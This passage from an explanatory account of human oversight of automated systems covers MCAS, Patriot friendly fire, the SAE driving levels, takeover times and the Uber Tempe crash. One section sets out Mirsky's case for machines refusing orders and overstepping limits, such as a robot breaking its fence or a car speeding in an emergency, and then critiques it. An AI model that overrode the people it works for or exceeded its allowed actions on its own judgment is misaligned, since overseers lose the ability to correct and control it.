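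The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) also acted without a command from the pilot. It was meant to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when the nose was high. It lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. But it relied on a single sensor to measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down unnecessarily.

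Each MCAS command could last more than nine seconds. Pilots could stop it with the electric trim switches on their control columns, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. To stop it for good, they had to cut off electric power to the stabiliser with two other switches. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610. According to Indonesia's accident investigators, the captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who did not counter it strongly enough. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they cut off power to the stabilizer motor that MCAS controlled and completed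 the flight.

Five months later, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did cut off the stabiliser's electric power, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser back by hand. The power later returned, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

Pilots therefore had several ways to override MCAS, but Boeing made optimistic assumptions about how they would use them. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not included the many alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic.

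The two systems' errors also have different effects. A false alarm in the F-16 normally makes the aircraft climb for a few seconds, though that could be dangerous if another aircraft is close above. The original MCAS repeatedly pushed an airliner towards the ground because of a false sensor reading. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and never pushes harder than pilots can counter by pulling back on the column.

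### When a machine should refuse an order

Mirsky (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* that machines should sometimes refuse instructions for the sake of the people they work with. Her main example is a trained guide dog, which will not move if its owner tells it to cross a road when a car is coming.

To do the same, a guide robot would have to go through five steps. It needs a standing objective, such as keeping its owner safe, and has to interpret the owner's immediate instruction. It then infers how the owner plans to reach their destination and checks whether that plan conflicts with the objective. If it does, the robot can suggest another route, ask a question or, if necessary, refuse. A robot that recognises the problem early may not have to refuse, because it could propose a different turn several streets before a dangerous crossing.

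Mirsky extends the argument to machines with more autonomy. A warehouse robot might break through its fence to remove explosives from a fire, and a driverless car might exceed its speed limit when a passenger needs urgent medical help. These examples are harder to defend than the guide dog, which prevents harm by staying still. The robot and the car would create new risks, possibly for people who had not agreed to them. The robot or the car might also be wrong about the emergency, as MCAS was when it acted on a false reading.

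Refusing to move can also put people in greater danger, for example when a car stops on a railway crossing with passengers inside because it suspects an obstacle. Horvitz's method of weighing gains against losses could apply to refusals too, though the person should still be able to overrule the machine if there is time. Mirsky's paper proposes a direction for research and does not measure how often a machine would refuse correctly.

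### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require that people be able to override some AI systems. Article 14 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include certain software for hiring, credit scoring and education. Providers will have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight will have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

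The people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

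These duties cover most of what a person needs to override a system, but Article 14 does not set a minimum time for doing so. A recruiter might have the training and authority to reverse a rejection but have to review 200 applications an hour, which leaves 18 seconds for each. Whether that counts as effective oversight will depend on how regulators and courts interpret the general requirement.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

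Article 14 would not apply directly to the F-16 or the 737 MAX, because the Act excludes military systems and leaves civil aircraft to aviation regulators.

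## 2002–2018: military scales and the case against levels

Armed forces specify uncrewed vehicles years before anyone operates them, so they have wanted a simple way to state how much a vehicle should do by itself. In 2002, Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory published a scale for uncrewed aircraft that ran from 0 (remotely piloted) to 10 (fully autonomous). It ranked aircraft mainly by ability, with those that could adapt to their own faults in the lower half and those that could cooperate with other aircraft higher up.

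Other agencies had their own scales. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008) lists five government bodies that had described levels of autonomy for their programmes, and a NASA project to do the same for a crewed spacecraft. A contractor working for two of these agencies might have had to meet two different definitions of the same term.

### Three scores instead of one

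In July 2003, NIST held a workshop at which people from more than 20 government organisations explained what they wanted to measure. They set up a working group to produce a common framework, ALFUS. Its first partner was the US Army's Future Combat Systems programme, which was then planning the largest family of robots in the Department of Defense.

An early version by Huang, Messina and Albus (2003), in *Toward a Generic Model for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*, had separate tiers for a vehicle's subsystems, the whole vehicle and groups of systems. The later framework describes an uncrewed system on three axes:

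- mission complexity, or how difficult the assigned work is;
- environmental complexity, which covers such things as terrain, weather and obstacles;
- human independence, or how far the system can do the work without interacting with people.

Each axis has its own set of detailed measurements. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Pavek and colleagues, 2006) described a spreadsheet for recording them and a summary model for people who needed only the overall levels. According to NIST, the working group renamed its central concept from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability". In the new terminology, a level of autonomy refers only to human independence.

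The reason for keeping the axes apart becomes clear if we add them up. Suppose that an inspector scores two imaginary vehicles from 0 to 10 on each axis:

| | Mowing robot | Rescue robot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mission complexity | 2 | 4 |
| Environmental complexity | 2 | 7 |
| Human independence | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

The total does not help buyers of either robot plan their staffing. The mowing robot cuts a fenced sports field at night while the groundskeeper sleeps, so a town that bought ten might need one person to look after them. The rescue robot crawls through a collapsed building with an operator steering it almost all the time, so a fire service that sent out ten would need about ten operators.

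Weighting the scores does not solve the problem. If human independence counts double, the mowing robot wins 20 to 13. If environmental complexity counts double, the rescue robot wins 19 to 14. The result depends on the buyer's priorities, and a buyer who knows those can look at the separate scores. There is also no reason to think one point of independence equals one point of environmental complexity.

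Even the three separate scores apply only to the conditions of the test. The mowing robot scores 8 for independence on a flat field, but it might get stuck within a metre in the collapsed building and score 0. The rescue robot might manage without an operator in an empty corridor. A full description of either vehicle therefore needs several sets of scores, one for each kind of mission and place. This makes ALFUS more informative than a single scale but more work to use.

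### The Defense Science Board rejects levels

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the Department of Defense stop using levels of autonomy. The board's task force had reviewed many of the studies of levels that the department had funded, and concluded that they did not help designers much and that the arguments over definitions had wasted time and money.

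The task force thought that programme managers had misused Sheridan's levels, which describe how a person and a computer are working together at a given moment. Managers had treated them as development milestones, each harder to build than the one before. Engineers then worked on the computer functions that the next level required and gave less attention to what the operator needed to work with them. When conditions changed in ways the software could not handle, the services had to assign more people.

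The task force also objected that a system can be at several levels at once, as the aircraft in the playbook example were.

In place of levels, the task force proposed that designers examine a system in three ways. They would start with the echelon, or position in the chain of command, at which each decision is made:

- A vehicle operator controls movement and sensors and monitors the vehicle's condition.
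- A section leader plans the mission, revises the plan and coordinates several vehicles.
- A mission commander assesses the wider situation and prepares for contingencies.

Software can take on work at any of these echelons. The task force found that the services had used it mostly to help vehicle operators, for example by following a route. Commanders assigning dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets still did much of the work by hand, although planning software suits that kind of problem.

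Designers would also look at how the division of work changes between the start of a mission, its main phase and its end. Finally, they would consider five trade-offs:

| Trade-off | What designers have to balance | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The best results in expected conditions, and the ability to cope with surprises | The system fails when conditions change |
| Plans | Following a plan efficiently, and checking that it still makes sense | The system continues with the wrong plan |
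| Impact | Central decisions, and decisions spread among several units | Coordination takes too much effort |
| Perspectives | A detailed local view, and a view of the whole area | People receive more data than they can use |
| Responsibility | Short-term and long-term goals | People and machines stop cooperating well |

Several of the task force's examples concern the Predator, a remotely piloted aircraft. The Predator collected so much more data that the services needed 30% more analysts to sort through it, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. The services had expected to keep 20 patrols of uncrewed aircraft in the air, but demand grew to 85 around the clock. A single patrol could need 170 people to support it.

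Automatic landing shows how the three views can be used together. It would change the vehicle operator's job only in the last phase of the mission, and would not change the commander's. The task force estimated that 30% of the Predator's operating costs could be reduced if the aircraft handled take-off and landing. A designer would have to weigh this saving against the loss of practice that Bainbridge described.

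The task force wanted the services to use more autonomy. It complained that they were neglecting proven functions, such as automatic landing and returning to base when communications fail. It also thought that existing software could let one part-time operator handle several small aircraft, each of which required two full-time people at the time.

The task force's framework is a good list of questions, but it gives designers no method for answering them, such as how to decide how much extra coordination to accept for a better view of the battlefield. The task force presented it as a starting point for others to refine. It based its case against levels on a review of programmes, and did not compare projects that used levels with similar projects that did not.

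### One minute to refuse

The task force gave deaths from friendly fire as an example of the new ways more autonomous systems can fail. One of its sources was a study of the Patriot, a US air-defence system that uses radar to find aircraft and missiles and fires interceptors at them.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both of its crew. On 2 April, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

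Nahavandi (2017), in *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots*, classifies the Patriot as a system with a human in the loop, because it can select a target but fires only after an operator confirms. The Patriot also has an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

A British board of inquiry examined how the crew used that chance with the Tornado. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The system sent an electronic request for identification and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

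The crew had the authority to refuse and enough time to press a button, but they lacked a good independent source of information. The symbol they saw for an incoming missile came from the same software whose judgement they were supposed to check. They also believed the missile might be coming for them, so waiting to find out seemed dangerous.

False alarms are a particular problem when there are many friendly aircraft and few enemy missiles. Suppose 10,000 friendly flights pass a battery and the software mistakes one in 1,000 for a missile. If the enemy fires ten missiles and the software identifies all of them, the crew sees 20 alarms, half of them false. The software classifies 99.9% of the friendly flights correctly, but a crew that approves every alarm will fire at ten friendly aircraft.

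Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw (2014), in *Myths of Automation, Part 2*, used an Army Research Laboratory review of the Patriot incidents to show the consequences of false beliefs about automation, and warned that this was not an isolated example. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018), in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, listed some of these beliefs: that automation reduces staffing, training needs and human error. A Patriot crew would have needed more training than before, because judging when the software is wrong is an additional skill.

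These incidents are strong evidence that a right of veto can give little protection. Estimating how often it fails would also require a count of the times crews correctly refused to fire. Other safeguards failed too. If the Tornado's identification equipment had answered the Patriot's request, the crew might never have faced the decision.

### Directive 3000.09

In November 2012, four months after the Defense Science Board published its report, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. It does not grade the whole weapon. Its categories depend on who selects the targets and whether an operator can stop the weapon from engaging them. In the version of January 2023, the categories are:

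| Category | Who selects the target | What an operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Choose the individual target or specific group of targets |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, once someone has activated it | Intervene and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage |
| Autonomous | The weapon, once someone has activated it | Possibly nothing after activation |

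Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons. Nahavandi describes the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, as operator-supervised. Once its crew activates it, the gun finds, tracks and fires at threats by itself, but it has an abort button.

The rest of the weapon's behaviour does not affect its category. A drone that takes off, crosses a mountain range and finds a radar station without help is still semi-autonomous if it then waits for an operator to select the station as its target. A much simpler drone that circles over an area and dives at any radar signal it detects is autonomous.

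The categories do not rank systems by how much control people have at each moment. A homing missile counts as semi-autonomous if an operator selected its target, even if nobody can call it back after launch. The crew of a Phalanx does not select each target but can stop the gun from firing.

The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not prohibit autonomous weapons, but under the 2023 version, senior officials must review most of them before formal development and again before the services field them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some operator-supervised systems that defend against incoming attacks. A former Pentagon official argues that myths about this policy are an obstacle to developing more autonomous weapons.

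The Patriot cases show a problem with the word "select". If software labels an aircraft as a missile and an operator with a minute to decide confirms the label, the operator has formally selected the target. To find out whether the operator exercised judgement, a reviewer has to ask what else the operator could see and how often crews in training reject a wrong label.

### Bradshaw's objections

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) welcomed the Defense Science Board's conclusions. They also argued that a single scale mixes two meanings of "autonomy". These are self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control.

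What a system can do and what it is allowed to do can differ. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more than NASA let them. A mistake could have ended the mission, so a large team of engineers directed them in detail. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite mistake, over-trust, is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. A rover with great ability and little freedom wastes engineers' time, and one with little ability and great freedom may drive off a cliff, yet both might get the same middling level.

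A very capable machine given freedom to match its ability can still cause trouble if the people around it cannot tell what it is doing, why, or when it will finish.

Bradshaw and colleagues gave seven further reasons for rejecting levels, some of them about measurement. They repeated the complaint that levels mix different kinds of work, such as deciding and reporting. They also argued that it is not always clear which of two arrangements is higher, and that the answer can depend on the task and the surroundings. Another objection was that levels encourage people to think of activities as sequential when they happen at the same time.

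Their other objections concern design. Levels describe how to divide work but not how team members can help each other. They do not require a machine to be understandable or usable, and they give little guidance to engineers writing the software. Sheridan and Verplank never meant their scale as a design guide, so this last criticism applies better to the people who later used it as one.

Bradshaw and colleagues also stressed that automation changes people's work instead of simply replacing it. They added that when technology makes a job more efficient, organisations often use the gain to demand more work. The growth from 20 patrols to 85 fits this pattern.

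They went further and called "autonomous system" a misnomer, because no machine or person can perform competently in every situation. This argument is less convincing, because engineers who use the term usually mean that a system works without intervention within a limited scope. NIST's definition of full autonomy explicitly includes that limit.

### One row of an interdependence analysis

As an alternative to levels, Johnson et al. proposed in *Coactive Design* (2014) that designers start from the ways people and machines depend on each other. Some of this dependence is unavoidable, as when a robot cannot lift a heavy object alone, and some is optional, as when one team member warns another about a step. Johnson et al. thought that managing the optional kind well often separates great teams from good ones.

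Their main tool is an interdependence analysis table. A designer divides a job into tasks and lists the abilities that each task requires. For each ability, the designer then considers who could do the work and who could help, and gives each of them a colour. The colours mean different things for the two roles:

| Colour | For the one doing the work | For the one helping |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make the work more efficient |
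| Yellow | Can do it, but not completely reliably | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some ability, but not enough | Has to help if the work is to succeed |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Johnson et al. illustrate this with a robot from earlier work by Terrence Fong. The robot can drive around obstacles but is not completely reliable at judging whether it could drive through one, such as tall grass. The row reads:

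| Task | Ability required | Robot doing the work | Person helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | Judge whether an obstacle is passable | Yellow | Yellow |

The two yellow cells show that the robot could do this alone, but a person could make it more reliable. If the designer decides to support that help, Johnson et al.'s three requirements apply. The person has to see the obstacle (observability), the person's answer has to change what the robot does (directability), and the robot has to ask before it drives on, so that the person can rely on being consulted (predictability).

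Fong met these requirements with a handheld computer that showed the person a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If the person did not answer in time, the robot decided for itself.

The picture matters as much as the question, as an invented example shows. Suppose the robot meets 100 obstacles and would misjudge ten of them. It asks about the 20 it finds most doubtful, which include eight of those ten. If the person answers every question correctly, only two mistakes remain. If the picture is so blurred that the person gets five of the 20 wrong, seven mistakes remain and most of the benefit is lost. Both cases would be at the same level on the 1978 scale, but the interdependence analysis would lead the designer to examine the picture.

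A full table would also include the opposite arrangement, in which the person drives and the robot helps, for example by detecting a drop that the driver cannot see on the screen. The designer can support both, so that one is available if the other fails.

Johnson et al. used the method in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Teams controlled a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk over rough ground, connect a hose and drive a vehicle. DARPA imposed a communication delay of at least half a second and rewarded teams for sending little data, partly to encourage autonomous solutions. Johnson's team accepted a lower score for data use so that the operator and the robot could work together more closely.

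For the hose task, the team left some work to whichever of the operator and the robot could do it better. The operator recognised the hose, because software would never have been as reliable. The robot kept its own balance, because the delay kept the operator from helping. Either could position the hand. For 99% of arm commands, the operator moved a virtual arm on the screen and the software worked out how to move the joints. The virtual arm turned red if the real arm could not reach that position. But the team had also kept a way to control each joint directly, and without it they would have failed three of the five hose runs.

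The team won with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. This suggests that the method can produce a very good system, but teams also differed in their engineers, operators and walking software. No other team with the same resources designed its robot around levels.

### The debate of 2018

In 2018, the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue on levels of automation. Johnson, Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich argued in it that designers should replace levels with interdependence analysis. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber's opening paper set out critics' claims that designers should not use some levels at all, that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, and that they do not address the right design question.

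Endsley defended levels in a reply titled *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design*. She argued that designers still have to decide how much of each function to give to the machine, and experiments had found that this choice affects people's workload, awareness and ability to recover from failures. She also thought other design choices were important, such as what the display shows and when control passes between person and machine. Kaber was more critical of the existing models, but he too wanted to improve them rather than abandon them, and he thought they could be combined with other design methods.

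Both sides accepted that one number cannot describe a whole system, and that a machine has to let people see what it is doing. They disagreed about whether levels can predict how people will perform. Endsley could cite decades of experiments, including those in the 2014 meta-analysis. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that such predictions need data that match the conditions of the new design. In 1951, Fitts and colleagues had called for research to provide such data. In 1985, Price found that methods for allocating functions still assumed that large amounts of this data would be available.

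They also disagreed about where a designer should begin. For Fong's robot, someone who works with levels would first compare a robot that decides alone with one that asks, measuring how many mistakes each makes and how busy the person is. Johnson and colleagues would first ask what the person needs to see to give a useful answer. A designer could do both, but a project with little time may have to choose which to do properly.

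Neither side had enough evidence to show whether thinking in levels or interdependence analysis leads to better designs. Most experiments on levels compared versions of the same system, so they tested only the effects of a level. The case for interdependence analysis rested on examples such as the robotics competition. A direct test would give several design teams the same job, assign half of them to each method, and have the same operators use all the resulting systems, including when something goes wrong.

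## Since 2012: the levels of driving automation

In 2012, the year the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy, a group at Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) published a set of levels for cars. The group was studying how automation would affect the law. Traffic law gives duties to drivers, so the group sorted systems into five categories, from "driver only" to "fully automated", by what the driver still had to do. In 2013, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published its own five levels, numbered 0 to 4.

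SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, largely adopted the German levels in its document J3016 and added a sixth, for a car that could drive wherever a person could. The first edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), defined only the top three levels in detail. The US Department of Transportation later used SAE's six levels in its policy on automated vehicles. According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, this made J3016 the de facto global standard.

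SAE International published the current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), in September. It keeps the six levels but rewords their short descriptions. Level 2, formerly "partial driving automation", is now described as driver support for steering and speed, with continual supervision by the driver. SAE made these changes to clarify the differences between levels, and warns that the short descriptions are not the definitions. It also says that J3016 is not a safety standard.

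### The parts of the driving task

J3016 divides up what it calls the dynamic driving task. Suppose a woman is driving home from work. Where to go and when to leave are strategic decisions, which J3016 leaves out of the task. The task begins once she is in traffic and includes tactical decisions, such as whether to overtake a lorry, and the small corrections to steering and speed that she makes without thinking. It also includes watching for objects and events and responding to them, for example noticing a cyclist ahead and slowing down.

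A driving automation system works only in certain conditions, which make up its operational design domain. One system might be limited to motorways, dry weather and speeds below 90 km/h. All the conditions have to hold at once, so the car leaves its domain if it starts to rain, even on a motorway. The limits usually reflect what the technology can do, but a manufacturer may also set them for business reasons.

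When the car reaches such a limit, or when something breaks, a person or the system has to respond, which J3016 calls the fallback. A person can continue driving manually, or either can bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, preferably off the road.

The levels depend on who does each part:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operational design domain |
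|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1. Support for steering or speed | Driver does one, system does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2. Support for steering and speed | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3. Automated driving, with a person on call | System | System | Person | Limited |
| 4. Automated driving in defined conditions | System | System | System | Limited |
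| 5. Automated driving wherever people can drive | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At levels 1 and 2, the system detects some objects, such as the car in front, but the driver has to watch for everything it might miss. According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), even a level 5 car may stop and wait in a blizzard that a typical skilled driver could not drive through.

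The level applies to whichever feature is switched on, so a car can be at several levels during one trip. The woman driving home might use level 1 cruise control on a country road, a level 3 feature in a motorway traffic jam, and a level 4 feature that parks the car after she gets out. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it intervenes only for a moment, and then the driver continues.

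The fallback also affects how quickly a person can override the system. A level 3 system must hand over control as soon as the person asks, because it relies on that person to deal with faults it may not detect. A level 4 system may delay the handover, for example to leave a convoy in which the gaps are too small for a human driver.

### A slow shuttle at level 4

The levels describe who does what, so they are a poor guide to how skilled a system is. A shuttle with no driver and nobody on call to take over its driving is at level 4, even if it only carries students around a fenced campus at 15 km/h. A car that steers, overtakes and changes motorways at 130 km/h across a whole continent solves a much harder problem, but it is at level 2 if its driver has to watch the road.

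The shuttle's surroundings make the fallback easy. If it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it stops in about 3 metres, and a stationary shuttle on a campus path is unlikely to cause a serious crash. The car, braking at the same rate, needs about 217 metres and may stop in a fast lane with traffic coming up behind. SAE points out that level 4 people movers have run at airports for decades, on fixed courses behind barriers, and that a level 3 car on open roads in bad weather has to meet a significantly higher technical standard.

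Level 4 also covers some of the hardest systems to build. Burton and colleagues compare level 3 driving on motorways, which grew out of driver assistance, with level 4 driving in cities. The city vehicles travel more slowly, but showing that they are safe is far harder. Without a backup driver, the specification has to cover what the vehicle does in every situation, including those with no completely safe action. The components also have to be more reliable, because nobody can switch off a faulty system and take over the driving.

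Two rules in the 2021 edition follow from treating levels as roles. SAE calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they name categories and do not rank systems by merit. It also rules out fractional levels such as 2.5. A feature that needs a person for the fallback only occasionally is still at level 3, because that person must always be available.

The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, and no set of tests can confirm the level. Under the definition, a person who falls asleep while using a level 3 feature is still responsible for the fallback. Likewise, a level 5 system that fails on one road remains level 5.

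This approach keeps the division of duties stable when the driver or the system performs badly, but it gives the manufacturer a lot of influence over who takes the blame. Suppose two companies install identical software that misses one dangerous obstacle every 50,000 km. One calls the feature level 2 and tells drivers to watch for such obstacles, while the other calls it level 4 and has to ensure that the car copes with them. The level shows only whose job it is to deal with the obstacles, and the software in the second car is no safer until the company does more engineering.

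### From level 2 to level 3

The person's job changes more between levels 2 and 3 than between any other two adjacent levels. A level 2 driver has to watch the road continuously and act without being prompted. At level 3, the person may stop watching but has to be ready to drive when the system signals.

Suppose a mattress falls off a lorry ahead. At level 2, the software might fail to recognise the mattress and keep driving towards it without sounding an alarm, so the driver has to see it and brake. At level 3, the system has to detect the mattress. If it cannot get past, it has to request help early enough for a person who was reading to look up, understand the situation and take over.

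Under J3016, the person at level 3 is still expected to notice obvious mechanical faults, such as broken suspension, even if the system gives no alert. Someone absorbed in a film might feel the car shake and assume the road is rough.

Drivers can have trouble telling levels 2 and 3 apart. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, note that regulators are moving towards level 2 systems that drivers can use with their hands off the wheel and that may initiate lane changes. To the driver, such a car looks much like a level 3 car, but the manufacturer still expects the driver to watch the road, which level 3 does not require while the system is driving.

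Kim and colleagues also cite a survey by Harms and colleagues in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, before the first level 3 car had reached the European market. In the same work, drivers felt less responsible for driving safely when a system's name included "auto" or "automatic" than when it included "assist".

Even specialists mix up the levels. Kim and colleagues describe lane-keeping assistance as level 1, but J3016 excludes such systems because they intervene only momentarily. A feature that continuously keeps the car in the centre of its lane would be level 1.

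### How long people take to take over

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the moment the car requests help, or a hazard appears, until the driver first brakes or steers. In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but the averages from individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

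Much of this spread comes from differences between the experiments. People reacted faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. They took longer when holding a phone or looking away from the road. A short takeover time may therefore reflect an urgent situation rather than a good handover by the car.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when nothing dangerous was happening. Half took longer than about 4.6 seconds, or about 6.1 seconds if they had been reading. The slowest took almost 26 seconds. Designers have to plan for these slow responses, which an average does not show.

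A 2014 simulator study by Merat and colleagues suggests that a person may respond to an alarm in time and then drive badly. Drivers in the study needed around 35 to 40 seconds after a handover to steer steadily again. This delay is one form of the out-of-the-loop problem.

Most of these experiments took place in simulators, where people know they cannot get hurt and expect to be tested. A commuter who has used the system for a year without a single request to take over might be much slower to respond. The figures are therefore better evidence of how widely people vary than of how long a particular driver will need on a real motorway.

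### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, was the first international regulation for approving level 3 cars. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but since January 2023 an amendment has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes.

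When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand and keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, the car begins slowing to a stop, normally at least ten seconds after the demand began. After a severe fault, it can begin slowing immediately. The car also has to check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available, for example by tracking eye or head movements. If a collision is imminent, it has to brake or swerve by itself.

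In ten seconds, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h, so at the higher speed the software has to recognise many problems from much further away. Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found, but shorter than the slowest times in both studies. If one driver in 100 takes longer than ten seconds, and cars issue 50,000 transition demands a day, a car will begin to stop on its own 500 times a day, sometimes in a lane of moving traffic.

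Under J3016, a car that can stop by itself is still level 3, not level 4, if it needs a person to perform the fallback in some cases. SAE calls stopping in the lane after an unanswered request a "failure mitigation strategy", and separates it from the fallback. An inattentive driver therefore does not necessarily crash when the ten seconds run out. But a stationary car on a motorway is a hazard, so the rule reduces the risk of a failed handover without removing it.

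### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

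| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---:|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification changed several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | The system recognised that a collision was imminent and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow down |
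| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |

The system had detected an object more than five seconds before the crash, but it never identified it as a pedestrian. Each time the software reclassified the object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it did not determine that the pedestrian was steadily crossing the road. Uber had also not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

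Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent false alarms from causing sudden braking. During that second, the system checked the hazard, or the operator could take over. After the delay, the system braked hard only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed down gradually and sounded an alarm, leaving emergency braking to the operator.

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it while Uber's system was driving so that the two wouldn't interfere with each other. In simulations for the investigation, Volvo's braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. In the other three, it reduced the speed at impact to below 10 miles per hour, compared with 39 in the actual crash.

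The operator had been looking down towards the centre console, where a phone was streaming a television programme, and looked up about one second before impact. The safety board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and failing to address their complacency. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

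J3016 describes this arrangement badly. Uber was developing a car to work without a driver, so it was level 4 by design, and under the 2021 edition a test driver's presence does not make such a car level 2. But the operator had much the same job as a level 2 driver. Bainbridge had warned in 1983 that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. Uber left one person to do this for hours at night and depended on her for emergency braking.

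### Who answers for the decision

The responsibility gap that Burton and colleagues describe concerns blame. For example, an engineer who trained part of a car's vision system might have had too little control to deserve blame if the car later misreads an unusual object. Burton and colleagues also describe a liability gap, in which the law cannot make anyone pay compensation, so the injured person bears the loss.

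The two gaps need different remedies. A law can require a company to compensate a victim even if nobody behaved badly, which closes the liability gap but does not settle who deserves blame. For the responsibility gap, Burton and colleagues propose that designers use reflective equilibrium, a method in which people compare their general principles with their judgements about particular cases and revise both until they fit together.

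In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studies cases in which people blame the wrong person. She compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" by absorbing the blame for a system over which they had limited control, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

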